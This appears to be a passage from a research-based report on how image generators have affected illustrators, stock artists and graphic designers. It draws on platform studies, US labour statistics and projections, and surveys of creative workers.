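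Sales of images made without AI fell by nearly the same percentage as the number of artists posting them, so the artists who kept working without AI sold about as much as before, on average. The decline mainly reflects artists who stopped posting such work, though some of them may have switched to AI. The 2025 figures are slightly worse for those who remained, with about 12 percent fewer sales each.

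The fall in sales of images made without AI is better established than the rise in total sales. The site shows whether a picture has ever sold but not when, so Goldberg and Lam assumed that every sale came in the month of publication. When they spread the sales over later months, the estimated rise in total sales in the 2025 version shrank from 48 to 13 percent, while the estimated fall for images made without AI stayed at about a third.

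"Quality" in the table means commercial appeal. Goldberg and Lam trained a model on pictures from before the change to predict whether an image would sell. Given one picture that had sold and one that hadn't, it would pick the right one about 72 percent of the time. Goldberg told Waikar that the artists who left were probably the weaker ones: "The good ones stay and the bad ones leave." But sales of images made without AI also became concentrated among fewer sellers, so some artists with a substantial share of the market seem to have left too.

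The 2025 version of the paper emphasises that the AI images added variety. The abstract of the 2026 version says they cluster closely, which may limit their value to buyers, while artists working without AI have moved into niches. Both can be true, since the AI images may differ from what a stock site already had and still look much like one another.

Much of the fall came before the change itself. In the six months between the announcement and the change, the number of new images made without AI dropped by 14 percent and their sales by 13 percent. Competition from AI images on the site can't explain much of that. Goldberg and Lam argue that weaker artists left at once and that the smaller selection then attracted fewer buyers. Some buyers may also have begun generating ordinary pictures elsewhere, but Goldberg and Lam doubt that this mattered much, because buyers use the site largely for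 its reliable sourcing and copyright.

The number of pictures of people made without AI fell by 17 percent, compared with 23 percent for other subjects. The site requires a signed release from anyone recognisable in a picture. A photographer can get one from a model, but the requirement is awkward to meet for a generated face that happens to resemble somebody.

### Illustrators and comic artists on Pixiv

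Pixiv is the largest site for sharing art in the style of Japanese comics and animation. NovelAI launched its image generator on October 3, 2022, three days before the leak that Zhang and colleagues used to study commissions in China. By November, about 22 percent of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-generated, but only 4 percent of new comics were.

In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) attribute this gap to consistency. They gave NovelAI the same prompt twice and got two pictures of a guitarist with different straps and shirt buttons. Either picture would work as a single illustration, but a reader would notice the change between two panels of a comic.

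The study compared about 675,000 illustrators with 60,000 comic artists, all of whom had posted before the launch. Over the next six months, the illustrators posted 10.1 percent less than they would have if their output had changed at the same rate as the comic artists'. The average illustrator posted about one and a half pictures a month, so the drop was about one picture each over the six months.

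| Illustrators | Change in posts relative to comic artists |
|---|---|
| All | −10.1% |
| Those who mostly post without links to sales sites | −9.4% |
| Those who mostly post with links to sales sites | −14.3% |
| Most productive 1 percent | about −15% |
| Least productive half | about +7% |

The larger fall among people who sell their work is a bad sign for professionals. The last two rows seem to contradict an earlier study, *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media* (2024), which concluded that AI couldn't compete with Pixiv's top creators but might hurt amateurs. However, "productive" here only means posting often, so an excellent painter who finishes one picture every two months belongs to the least productive half.

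Fewer than 0.5 percent of the illustrators already on Pixiv before the launch switched to posting mostly AI pictures. Illustrators who joined after the launch posted about 90 percent of the AI content, and those who mainly used AI averaged 15 pictures a month. Pixiv's labels don't show who used a generator only for a sketch or a background, so more of the existing illustrators may have used one that way.

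Viewers also paid less attention to each illustration. Pixiv users bookmark pictures they want to keep, and artists try to turn them into paying subscribers. After the launch, illustrations received 28 to 32 percent fewer bookmarks per month relative to comics. The size of the drop is uncertain because the two groups had already begun to diverge in the two months before the launch. Kim and colleagues attribute the early divergence to an unusually large comics fair in August.

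To test for direct competition, Kim and colleagues compared franchises such as Pokémon and the video game Genshin Impact. For each franchise, they divided the monthly number of AI illustrations after the launch by the monthly number of all illustrations before it. Their estimates imply that bookmarks fell by about 45 percent more in a franchise with a ratio of 0.5 than in one with no AI illustrations. Posts fell by only about 7 percent more, a difference that could be due to chance. Illustrators clearly lost more viewers where AI illustrations were more common, but it is less clear that they also cut back more on posting there.

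Some illustrators tried to avoid the competition. Those who had relied most on tags popular with AI users began to use them less, and those in the most crowded franchises drew characters from slightly more franchises than before.

### Whether consistency still protects comics

The Pixiv study compares illustrators with comic artists, so if comic artists also had losses, the true loss for illustrators was more than 10.1 percent.

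The data end in March 2023, and the technical reason for the gap is weaker now that models can work from a reference picture of a character. But Li and colleagues' interviews and the *ExpressEdit* tests showed in 2026 that consistency is still imperfect, and a model has many chances to get a detail wrong in a comic of two hundred panels.

Comics are therefore probably more exposed than they were in 2023, but no later figures from Pixiv show by how much. Repeating the comparison between illustrations and comics today could be misleading, because if generators now reduced both by 20 percent, the comparison would show no effect.

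The question matters to designers because many of them make matching sets, such as icons, packaging for a product range, or a mascot in twelve poses. This work had the same protection as comics and is losing it for the same reason.

### Artists who held work back on DeviantArt

Artists can also post less because they don't want AI companies to have their pictures. DeviantArt, one of the oldest and largest art-sharing sites, introduced an image generator called DreamUp on November 11, 2022. The site made all its artwork available for AI training by default and reversed the default two days later, but many artists had already protested, stopped posting or closed their accounts.

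*Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin, 2024) followed 4,388 digital artists and 559 craft artists (who make things like jewellery and dolls) from 2021 to 2023. DeviantArt had featured work by all of them before 2021, and none used AI, as far as Lin could tell from their tags and descriptions. Lin's largest estimate for the whole group is that the digital artists posted 21 percent less, relative to the craft artists, after DreamUp arrived. A simpler linear model gives a 12 percent drop, which could be due to chance, and versions that limit the influence of extreme cases give 10 to 19 percent.

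Lin thinks the artists were withholding pictures rather than making fewer. Of the artists in the study, 1,467 also had professional or business accounts on Instagram. Their posts on DeviantArt fell by 24 percent, but their posts on Instagram showed no clear change. Views and downloads per picture on DeviantArt didn't clearly fall, so the artists didn't seem to be giving up for lack of an audience. They also weren't holding back their best work in particular.

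The evidence fits this explanation but doesn't rule out others. The margin of error runs from an 18 percent fall to an 8 percent rise for Instagram, and from a 24 percent fall to a 37 percent rise for views on DeviantArt, so a moderate loss of attention could easily have gone undetected.

Two Chinese art sites provide better evidence that a site's stance on AI affects how much artists post. According to *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior*, artists became less active on Lofter after it launched an image generator and more active on Graffiti Kingdom after it banned AI art. A Marketing Science Institute summary puts the fall at more than 15 percent and describes the rise as temporary. Lin also cites an earlier paper on Lofter, which found that the fall persisted after the site removed its generator. Competition from the generator's pictures had presumably eased by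 then, so lasting distrust may explain why artists remained less active.

DeviantArt denies that it is in decline. According to Tubefilter (2026), the company says that it has nearly 110 million registered users, up from about 36 million when the website-building company Wix bought it, and that its creators made $23 million in sales in 2025, twelve times the 2022 figure. Both claims could be true alongside Lin's result, because newcomers can more than replace the established artists who post less. Registered users also include people who no longer visit, and the sales figure doesn't separate AI art from other work.

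### Artists who adopted generators

About 11 percent of the artists in Lin's full sample had posted at least one picture tagged as AI. These artists posted 55 to 60 percent more after DreamUp arrived, although linear estimates of the increase are lower, at 37 to 39 percent, and could be due to chance.

In *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025) asked whether the extra work that artists produce with image generators contains new ideas. Two of them had earlier found that artists who adopted generators produced more, but their ideas became less novel on average. The new study covers 31,076 digital artists from August 2021 to December 2023 and matches adopters with similar artists who didn't use AI.

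The researchers extracted each picture's subject as text and placed it on a mathematical map where similar subjects lie close together. They then drew a boundary around each group's subjects and counted the pictures on it, which they treated as the most novel. The two groups were about equal before generators were available. After the release of Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022, the adopters' boundary grew faster and had more pictures on it.

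The adopters produced more novel pictures by making more pictures overall, but the share that were novel fell. To illustrate with invented figures, an artist might go from one novel picture in ten to two in thirty. Zhou and colleagues found no sign that people working with generators came up with better ideas than the extra attempts alone would produce.

At first a small group of adopters contributed most of the novel pictures, but this changed as the tools spread. The top tenth had nearly 35 percent of the pictures on the boundary before generators arrived, and about 23 percent by the end of 2023. If many more people can come up with an unusual subject, the idea for a picture is less likely to protect a designer's income. But the study measures only what the pictures show, not how well the artists finished them or whether a client would have paid for them.

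### Picture suppliers and commissioned designers

A designer usually starts work after a client has agreed to pay, whereas a stock photographer makes a picture first and hopes to sell it. Artists on Pixiv and DeviantArt often post for free to attract paying customers, so the number of posts can fall when paid work increases. In the same winter that illustrators posted less on Pixiv, orders for anime portraits more than tripled, relative to wallpapers, on the Chinese commission site that Zhang and colleagues studied. The two sites serve different countries, so this doesn't prove that illustrators posted less because they were busy, but it shows why posts are a poor measure of employment.

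The labels don't show how the content of the work has changed either. On the stock site, a photograph with a generated sky and a picture made from a single prompt both count as AI. Some sellers surely repair and composite their pictures, but they have little financial reason to. In one of Goldberg and Lam's examples, a subscriber pays $30 a month for ten images and the artist receives $1 for each. About 73 percent of the images had never sold. If a picture has a 27 percent chance of earning $1, an artist who spends half an hour repairing it makes about 54 cents an hour on average.

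Designers use stock pictures as raw material. The designer of the festival poster might buy a photograph of a lake and still have to add the heron, the title and the logos. The stock site kept its prices the same when it admitted AI images, so its buyers got more choice but didn't save money. At about $3 a picture, they had little left to save. Buyers save more when a cheap picture replaces one that an illustrator would have drawn to order.

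Suppose a client pays $800 for a poster, of which $500 goes to the designer and $300 to an illustrator (these figures are also invented). If a $10 generated picture replaces the illustration, the poster costs $510. With a price elasticity of 0.5, clients would order about 25 percent more posters. The designer would earn about 25 percent more, and the illustrator would earn nothing. In this case the generator complements the designer's labour and substitutes for the illustrator's.

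Designers gain only if clients keep hiring them. The stock site's customers include businesses, bloggers and journalists, and its records don't include what they do with the pictures. A company that buys an image for a pamphlet may send it to a designer, or an employee may put it into a template. If a fifth of the poster clients did their own layout, the designers' 25 percent gain would disappear.

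## Employment, vacancies and official projections

If companies that buy cheaper pictures also stop employing people to lay them out, official employment figures should eventually show it. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics regularly surveys employers on how many graphic designers they employ and what they pay them, and it publishes a new ten-year projection for the occupation every year.

### Fewer designers on payrolls

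The first row of the table comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The others come from Adobe's *The economic state of creative professions* (2026), which compiles the Bureau's data.

| Date | Graphic designers employed | Median annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 212,720 | $58,910 |
| May 2024 | 214,260 | about $61,300 |
| May 2025 | 197,830 | $62,960 |

Between May 2024 and May 2025, the number of graphic designers on payrolls fell by 16,430, or 7.7 percent. Sampling error is unlikely to explain this, because the standard error of the 2023 count was 0.7 percent, or about 1,500 jobs.

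The fall is more striking because the survey responds slowly to change. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), each estimate pools six rounds of questionnaires from three years, so consecutive annual estimates share four rounds. If the Bureau simply averaged the rounds, the two new ones would need to show about 23 percent fewer designers than the two from three years earlier that they replaced to produce this fall. The Bureau's actual method is more complicated, so this figure is rough. But some of the decline probably happened before May 2024, and some may not have reached the estimates yet.

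Total US employment rose by 0.8 percent over the same year, according to the Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses in roles exposed to AI*, so a general recession wasn't the cause. Graphic designers are among the 18 occupations that the Bureau listed in 2024 because it expected AI to affect them, according to Gizmodo's *American jobs with AI exposure really are starting to disappear, data show*. Employment in the 18 together fell by only 0.2 percent, or by 1.6 percent without medical secretaries, whose numbers are growing with the healthcare industry. Designers therefore did much worse than most of the occupations on the list.

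Besides AI, the decline of printing and publishing may also explain some of the 16,430 jobs lost. In 2023 about an eighth of employed designers, 27,520 people, worked for printers or for publishers of newspapers, magazines and books, and many of those businesses were shrinking long before image generators existed. But if a tenth of those design jobs had disappeared in a single year, that would explain only about 2,750 of the losses.

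### The official outlook turns negative

The Bureau's ten-year projections for graphic designers have worsened steadily. The two oldest projections in the table come from O*NET OnLine's *Arkansas Employment Trends* and SNHU's *Graphic Design*, and the third comes from Adobe. The newest, published in August 2026, comes from WageDex's *Art Director Job Outlook*, which republishes the Bureau's figures. Openings include both new jobs and existing jobs that people leave.

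| Decade | Projected change in graphic design jobs | Openings a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–32 | +3% | 22,800 |
| 2023–33 | +2% | 21,100 |
| 2024–34 | +2.1% | 20,000 |
| 2025–35 | −1.7% | 16,000 |

A fall of 1.7 percent is about 4,500 jobs over ten years, if the starting number is close to the 265,900 the Bureau gave for 2024. (That number is higher than the payroll count because it includes the self-employed.) Employers had just shed more than three times as many jobs in one year. The projection starts from 2025, so it implies the decline will slow to less than 0.2 percent a year.

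Earlier projections were too optimistic even without a sudden change in technology. CareerPlanner's *Job Outlook for Graphic Designers* reproduces the projection for 2016–26, which was for growth of 12,500 jobs from a base of 266,300. Eight years later the number of jobs had hardly changed, although the occupational codes were revised in between, which makes the comparison less exact.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) assumes that technology will advance at about its historical pace, and makes exceptions for particular occupations only when there is convincing evidence. It says that generative AI may limit demand for some jobs in arts, design and media, but doesn't say by how much. The Bureau warns that its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology advances much faster than in the past.

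That warning probably applies already, since the best AI agents' success rate on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold in about a year. The projections also assume full employment in the final year. If AI raised productivity equally in every industry, the Bureau's method would project higher output and the same number of jobs. The projections can therefore show work moving between occupations, but not AI reducing the total amount of work.

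The Bureau of Labor Statistics published a rating of each occupation's exposure to AI, from low to very high, with the new projections. According to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, the Bureau ranked 831 occupations on five outside measures. Three estimate how much of the work AI could help with, and the other two are based on how people use Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. The Bureau used the middle rank from each set to sort the occupations into four groups.

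These ratings provide little information about image generators. Most of the five measures leave out image generation, and the three theoretical ones are based on AI as it was in mid-2023 or earlier. They also treat the tasks in a job as independent, an assumption that Garicano and colleagues dispute in their argument about strong bundles. The Bureau says that a high rating isn't a forecast of job losses.

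Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) found that the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects slower job growth through 2034 in occupations where people already use AI more. Some of this correlation could come from the Bureau's own method, because its staff used AI exposure scores to decide which occupations to examine for effects of AI, according to Bureau slides published by the National Academies.

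### A forecast from 2013

Before image generators, researchers thought design was hard to automate. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford estimated the chance that computers could take over each of 702 occupations, perhaps within a decade or two. They and a group of machine-learning experts labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model to predict those labels from nine ratings in the O*NET database, and applied it to all 702. Their estimate for graphic designers was 8.2 percent.

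Two of the nine ratings Frey and Osborne used were for originality and knowledge of the fine arts, which they took to be obstacles to automation. Graphic designers need both, and O*NET OnLine's current entry for them lists originality first among abilities.

Frey and Osborne's score is hard to refute, because the occupation still exists and a fall of 7.7 percent in one year is far from full automation. They were also estimating what computers would be able to do, not how many people would lose their jobs. Their reasoning has held up less well, because it treats originality as an obstacle to automation. In the PhotoshopRequest study, AI models did better on requests that left them creative freedom than on exact ones, the opposite of what that reasoning suggests. Other old forecasts may have the same weakness. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) describes a renewed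 concern that these forecasts understate the range of occupations exposed.

### Designers and art directors

The Bureau now projects that employment will hold up better for art directors than for designers and illustrators, as would be expected if design work is shifting from making pictures to directing their production. The table compares the Bureau's last two sets of projections.

| Occupation | 2024–34 | 2025–35 | Median pay, May 2025 |
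|---|---|---|---|
| Art directors | +4.2% | +4.2% | $114,850 |
| Graphic designers | +2.1% | −1.7% | $62,960 |
| Special effects artists and animators | +1.6% | −0.3% | $102,030 |
| Fine artists, including illustrators | −1.2% | −2.9% | $55,490 |
| All occupations | +3.1% | +3.5% | not given |

The outlook worsened for all three occupations that mainly make images and stayed the same for art directors. Employment of craft artists, whose products a generator can't make, should grow by 2 percent by 2035, according to WageDex.

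Taken at face value, these projections give weak support to the claim that work is shifting towards directing. The Bureau expects about 5,900 more art directors and roughly 4,500 fewer graphic designers by 2035. Combined employment in the two occupations would grow by about 0.3 percent, compared with 3.5 percent for all jobs, so the share of art directors would rise while the total hardly changed. But these are forecasts, and if the Bureau lowered its projection for designers because of generative AI, they already include the assumption that AI affects designers more than art directors.

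Counts of existing jobs are better evidence, and they also show art directors doing better than graphic designers. The Bureau's total for art directors rose about 4 percent, from 135,000 in 2024 to 140,200 in 2025, while the number of graphic designers on payrolls fell. Both occupations depend on marketing budgets, so a general cut in those budgets wouldn't easily explain the difference.

The two counts differ because the one for art directors includes the self-employed. Only 53,070 art directors were on payrolls in May 2025. A designer who loses a job and starts working alone can choose a new title, and "art director" sounds better to clients than "graphic designer". Some of the increase could therefore come from designers who lost their jobs. The change in payroll jobs for art directors over the same year would be a fairer comparison.

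A shift should appear in vacancies before it appears in employment, because employers can stop advertising for designers long before their current ones leave. Goldman Sachs economists quoted in the Daily Herald found in May 2026 that openings had fallen below their pre-pandemic level in occupations where AI is likely to substitute for workers. Openings fell more gradually where AI is likely to assist workers or has little to do with their jobs. The finding covers the whole economy and doesn't show which group includes designers.

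The same method would be a good test of the claim that work is shifting if it compared advertisements for designers, retouchers and illustrators with those for art directors and creative directors. If work were shifting without being lost, there would be roughly one new directing job for each lost production job, or the number of designer jobs would hold steady while their advertisements increasingly asked for compositing and prompt direction. If directing jobs also fell, but more slowly than production jobs, the content of the work would be shifting while the amount declined.

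### Which design jobs are growing

Claims that design jobs are growing often refer to occupations other than graphic design. Nossi College of Art's *Is Graphic Design Still a Good Career in 2026?* cites the World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025*, a survey of more than 1,000 employers in 55 countries. The survey ranked graphic designer as the eleventh fastest-declining job through 2030, while designers of user interfaces, the screens and controls of websites and apps, were among the fastest-growing. The college, which has an interest in attracting students, concludes that the decline of the job title does not mean the discipline is declining.

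Employers' expectations aren't counts of jobs, but these came before the official projections changed. The Bureau still projected slow growth for graphic designers at the time, and it moved towards the employers' view only in August 2026.

Employment in interface design has grown faster than once projected. Noble Desktop, a design school, quotes an older projection that the number of web and digital interface designers would rise from just over 100,000 in 2021 to more than 118,000 in 2031. The Bureau of Labor Statistics already counted 128,900 in 2024. According to Adobe, their median pay outpaced inflation by 17.8 percent between 2015 and 2025, while graphic designers' pay lagged it by 1.2 percent.

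This helps graphic designers who can move into interface design. But interface designers plan how people move through a site and test whether its functions work, which is very different from illustrating a festival poster. The job may not offer lasting security either. Web design's share of Upwork posts is shrinking, and Figma Make narrowed designers' lead over product managers.

Other claims of growth come from misread data. Data USA, a website that presents government statistics, lists 261,527 graphic designers in 2018 and 278,467 in 2024. That is total growth of 6.48 percent over six years, or about 1 percent a year, but the site reports 6.48 percent as the average annual growth. The 2024 figure has a margin of error of roughly 13,000, and if the 2018 figure is about as uncertain, the whole increase could be due to chance. A careers page at Arizona State University projects 5.9 percent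 growth for graphic designers from 2025 to 2035, while the Bureau projects a decline.

### Jobs for beginners

Annual openings matter more to a design graduate than total employment, and they have fallen faster. The latest projection has 4,000 fewer openings a year than the previous one, a drop of 20 percent. The switch from slow growth to slow decline in projected employment accounts for only about 1,000 of these. The rest must come mainly from a lower estimate of how many designers will leave the occupation each year and need replacing.

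More openings for art directors wouldn't help most graduates. According to Adobe's summary, a new graphic designer typically has a year or less of experience, while an art director has more than five years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics describes the usual path as an internship, then a job as a designer, then perhaps promotion to art director. If employers cut designer jobs, they will have fewer people to promote later.

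Part of the rise in pay may also reflect a loss of junior jobs. Graphic designers' median pay rose by 2.7 percent in the year when the number of jobs fell by 7.7 percent. In an invented example, a studio pays three juniors $42,000 each and seven experienced designers $68,000 each. If it lets one junior go, average pay rises by 3.4 percent although nobody gets a raise. Between 2023 and 2025, the mean salary of graphic designers in the United States rose by 9 percent and the median by 7 percent, so pay seems to have grown faster towards the top of the pay range. That is consistent with a loss of junior jobs, but also with larger raises for senior designers.

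Evidence from other occupations makes a loss of junior jobs more plausible. According to Digital Watch's *AI exposure highlights jobs most at risk*, companies have been slower to hire young people for jobs highly exposed to AI, while overall unemployment has hardly changed since late 2022. Both can be true because an employer can shrink a department by not replacing people who leave, and a graduate who takes a job in a shop instead doesn't count as unemployed.

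The most exposed occupations in that study include programmers, customer service representatives and financial analysts. The study uses Anthropic's measure of exposure, which is based on what people do with Claude. If an agency used Midjourney to do a junior's picture research, that use would not appear in those records, so the measure could easily miss what is happening to junior designers.

### Why payrolls and freelance platforms disagree

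Demirci and colleagues found that freelance design posts fell within a year of the first public image generators, but the number of designers on payrolls didn't fall until the May 2025 employer survey. Both findings can be right because they cover different people. The employer survey leaves out the self-employed, so it would not have shown even a large loss of freelance work in 2023. Self-employed designers account for most of the gap between the Bureau's two counts for 2024, 214,260 and 265,900.

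Companies can also end freelance work more quickly than they can dismiss staff. Suppose a brewery employs one designer and spends $20,000 a year on freelance illustrations. The designer can now make those pictures with a generator, so the brewery stops hiring illustrators. It will probably reconsider the designer's own job only when the designer leaves or the budget gets tight. In the meantime, AI has reduced paid work without changing the payroll figures. The Bureau also counts a part-time employee the same as a full-time one, so it would miss a cut in the designer's hours.

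Broad occupational codes also hide changes in the work. O*NET OnLine lists brand designers, production artists and technical illustrators under the code for graphic designers, while other illustrators share a code with painters and sculptors. If an agency replaced ten production artists with ten brand designers who direct generators, the official count would stay the same, even though this would be a clear example of the shift claim.

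Changes in interest rates and advertising budgets can affect both sets of figures independently of AI. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates steeply in 2022 and 2023, just as image generators spread, and companies trying to save money often cut marketing early. The freelance studies account for this by using comparison groups, unless design budgets are unusually sensitive to interest rates. The 7.7 percent fall on payrolls is a raw change with no comparison group, so part of it could reflect weaker spending on marketing.

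## What designers and their employers report

Unlike official job counts, surveys and interviews can show how designers spend the day, what they charge and why a client stopped hiring them. However, the answers depend on who takes part and who is asking. Many surveys also cover "creatives" in general, including writers, photographers and film-makers, so their results apply only loosely to graphic designers.

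### How many use AI, and for which tasks

Most creative workers in recent surveys use AI. *Four in five designers (81%) say AI dulls creativity* (2026), from DIGIT Lab, a research centre at the University of Exeter, reports that 94 percent of British creatives use AI in some part of their process and 42 percent rely on it daily. Woodbridge and O'Hare cite a 2025 Adobe survey of 16,000 creators in eight countries, 86 percent of whom used generative AI.

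The share of finished work declared as using AI is much lower than the share of designers who say they use it. D&AD, a British non-profit, runs one of the main awards for design and advertising. In 2026, 27.6 percent of entries declared some use of AI, more than double the share a year earlier, according to Creative Bloq's *Replacing creative jobs with AI could have a hidden cost* (2026). A designer who asks ChatGPT for headline ideas once a month counts as a user in a survey, even if the finished designs contain nothing made by AI. Some entrants may also prefer not to declare their use of it.

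DIGIT Lab's figures on attitudes need to be read more cautiously. It reports that 81 percent of designers think AI dulls creativity, compared with 63 percent of writers and journalists. One of the survey questions, quoted in Dezeen's *Designers most likely among creatives to believe AI dulls creativity*, asked whether AI work "often feels homogenised and less likely to connect with audiences". That wording is easy to agree with because it includes two criticisms and no praise.

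Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) has the most useful figures on individual tasks. In late April 2026, Adobe surveyed 1,433 people in the United States and Britain without identifying itself. Creative professionals made up 606 of them, and the rest were hobbyists or others whose main job may not be creative work. The table shows how many of the American photography professionals made substantial use of generative AI for each of four tasks.

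| Task | Substantial use of AI |
|---|---|
| Removing distracting background elements | 57.6% |
| Compositing several images | 50.0% |
| Retouching colour and tone | 45.1% |
| Setting up camera and lighting | 8.1% |

The survey covered 403 American professionals across all disciplines, so it included fairly few photographers. If there were 80, the margin of error on the 50 percent figure would be about 11 points either way.

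Under the shift claim, people would move into compositing and retouching, but many photographers already do these tasks with AI. Removing a bystander with Generative Fill is still editing, but it takes seconds. Adobe thinks the freed time has gone into choosing, directing, dealing with clients and taking responsibility for how a picture was made. Its survey covered whether people used AI for a task, how they felt about it and whether AI was good enough, but didn't measure hours, so the claim about time depends on interviews.

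Adobe calls the change "redistribution rather than replacement". A survey of working creatives can't establish that, because it leaves out designers who have quit the field. Adobe also sells the tools, and the 8 percent rise in vacancies it cites comes from comparing advertisements collected from different sources.

Clients don't all treat AI the same way. One art director told Adobe the team could use generated people in storyboards but not in final advertisements. Several other respondents said they were making fewer social media posts because clients now generated their own. Both accounts fit the idea that clients who need only adequate pictures will stop hiring designers first.

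*From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing* (Amin, Dutoit and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight people who edit images. An architect preferred AI for fast editing and manual tools for final presentations. A designer of app interfaces called AI "hit or miss". The eight also included a tattoo artist, a software developer and a hobbyist. Only two were designers by profession, so the interviews are weak evidence about the design trade.

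Amin and colleagues then built an editor that turns a request such as "more dramatic" into a set of sliders with suggested starting values. Twelve other people tried it and strongly preferred it to choosing the controls themselves, though they felt less in control. The editor selects the settings that make a picture dramatic, but users still decide how dramatic it should be, and they often changed the suggested values.

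### Commissions lost to AI

Trade bodies have asked their members whether they have lost work to AI. In the most quoted British figures, 26 percent of illustrators have lost commissions and 37 percent have lost income. Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Creative Industries Call for an AI Regulatory Framework* gives both figures in its coverage of *Brave New World?*, a report that five creators' organisations published in January 2026.

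Those figures were already two years old, as they come from a survey that the Society of Authors ran in January 2024, according to the European Writers' Council's *SoA Survey UK* (2024). The Society has 12,500 members and received 787 responses. Respondents included novelists, journalists, translators and other writers, and only some were illustrators. If there were 100 illustrators, the 26 percent would be 26 people. Among the illustrators, 12 percent had used generative AI in their work, and 5 percent had done so because a publisher or other client asked them to.

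The newer figures from *Brave New World?* that Publishers Weekly reports are for authors. The Independent's *Nearly three-quarters of musicians fear AI will threaten their careers* says the report found that nearly a third of illustrators had lost commissions or had projects cancelled, a figure that probably comes from a separate survey. The Association of Illustrators, one of the five organisations, has since begun collecting new evidence through a questionnaire, *AI and the Future of Illustration*. Its introduction tells respondents that some illustrators already face reduced fees and shorter deadlines, and that the results will inform policymakers. Illustrators who have lost work are probably more likely to fill it in.

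The Association of Photographers asked photographers the same questions in January 2025 and January 2026. Both times, 58 percent of respondents said they had lost commissions to generative AI, according to Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work* (2026). The average reported loss rose from £14,400 to £34,900.

| Who answered | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
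| Illustrators in the Society of Authors' survey | January 2024 | 26% lost work, 37% lost income |
| Association of Photographers | January 2025 | 58% lost commissions |
| Association of Photographers | January 2026 | 58% lost commissions |

About 600 of the association's 3,000 members replied in 2026, so roughly 350 people said they had lost commissions. The share of all members who lost commissions could therefore range from 12 percent, if none of the other 2,400 did, to 92 percent, if all of them did. The true share is surely well inside that range, but the survey doesn't show where.

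The average loss is even less certain. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) puts the total at about £1 million, which is only 29 people's losses at the average of £34,900. A few photographers with large advertising contracts could easily account for most of it. The respondents' income also rose by 10 percent over the year, but the Association of Photographers' press release *Brave New World?* (2026) says it fell by 142 percent, which is impossible. That figure is the increase in the average reported loss.

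Respondents can also misjudge why they lost work, because clients who stop commissioning rarely explain. Visual artists in Britain were struggling financially long before image generators became widely available in 2022, so the generators can't have caused most of the fall in their incomes. CREATe's *Earnings and Contracts of UK Visual Artists* (2024), a survey of 1,451 artists, found a median income of £12,500, about 40 percent lower than in 2010.

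Illustrators' accounts differ sharply. In Creative Boom's *AI and the future of commercial illustration*, one said they were busier than ever, while another, with 16 years' experience and clients such as Adobe and Universal, was for the first time thinking of leaving the trade. The illustrator Kyle Webster had been to six conferences in a year and found that most freelancers without an agent were struggling.

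The Daily Cartoonist's *State of Illustration 2025* (2025) reports that median earnings in the United States and Britain are rising for full-time illustrators but shrinking for part-timers. The full-time median can rise without anyone earning more if the lowest-paid full-timers lose clients and go part-time.

Creative Boom's *Illustrator pricing in 2026* (2026) reports that only a fifth of 403 illustrators said without qualification that they felt fairly paid. The 90 in Britain who gave a usable day rate charged £350 on average. Low pay alone isn't evidence of an effect of AI, and connecting either figure with image generators would require answers to the same questions from 2021.

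### Individual gains in a shrinking market

Many people both like the tools and fear them. In one Adobe survey, 85.6 percent of working creatives felt positive about AI on balance, and 46.2 percent were likely to call it a threat to their profession. If the same people answered both questions, at least 31.8 percent held both views.

Naim Bin Hasan, a researcher at Syracuse University, found the same mixture among 30 Bangladeshi freelancers who were interviewed for *Using the Tool That Replaces You* between May and August 2025. Twenty-one used generative AI in their work, 16 said it was replacing freelance work, and 13 reported both. Of the 11 who worked in design and media, seven said it was replacing work, and six of those seven used it themselves.

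Most of the 16 people expected others to suffer. Some thought the risk was to beginners or people who didn't keep their skills up to date, and others thought it was to basic tasks such as banners and simple logos. A web developer thought graphic designers were in trouble but web work was safe. However, according to one designer, a logo that used to take three to five days now takes at most 15 minutes, and that affects the price for everybody.

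A student who had left graphic design for academic writing said that freelancers in their circle used to have an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than five dollars, but that people now charge one, two or three. The student blamed inexperienced newcomers first, then template services such as Canva, and AI as well.

A client may not have to use AI to get a lower price. When one freelancer who did marketing work asked why a client had offered less for a design, the client replied, "I can do this with AI, too." The client might have been bluffing, but a freelancer who needs the money can't easily find out.

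Hasan calls this situation an "adoption bind". Designers who refuse to use AI have to work slowly at the new, lower price, while those who adopt it keep up but have no advantage once everyone else uses it too. An invented example shows how one designer can do well while the trade as a whole loses income.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a logo | $5 | $2 |
| Logos ordered a month | 100 | 150 |
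| Income of all ten freelancers | $500 | $300 |
| Logos made by the fastest freelancer | 10 | 60 |
| Income of the fastest freelancer | $50 | $120 |
| Average income of the other nine | $50 | $20 |

The fastest freelancer would truthfully tell an interviewer that AI had more than doubled their income. The trade's total revenue would still have fallen by 40 percent, because orders rose too little to make up for the lower price.

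Hasan didn't measure whether adopting AI lowers prices, and none of the 30 interviewees said that their own use of AI had lowered them. Only three directly mentioned pressure on prices, one of them in design. Most of the interviewees were students whom Hasan reached through personal networks and Facebook groups. The interviews are good evidence of how a client can use AI to bargain, but not of how often it happens.

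A larger British project had similar findings. *Creative industry workers feel job worth and security under threat from AI*, a summary from Queen Mary University of London, describes surveys and workshops with 335 creative workers in 2024. The workers reported worse pay and job security but some gains in productivity or learning, and freelancers were most at risk, according to the summary. The researchers worked with unions and freelancers' associations, whose most worried members may have been the most eager to take part.

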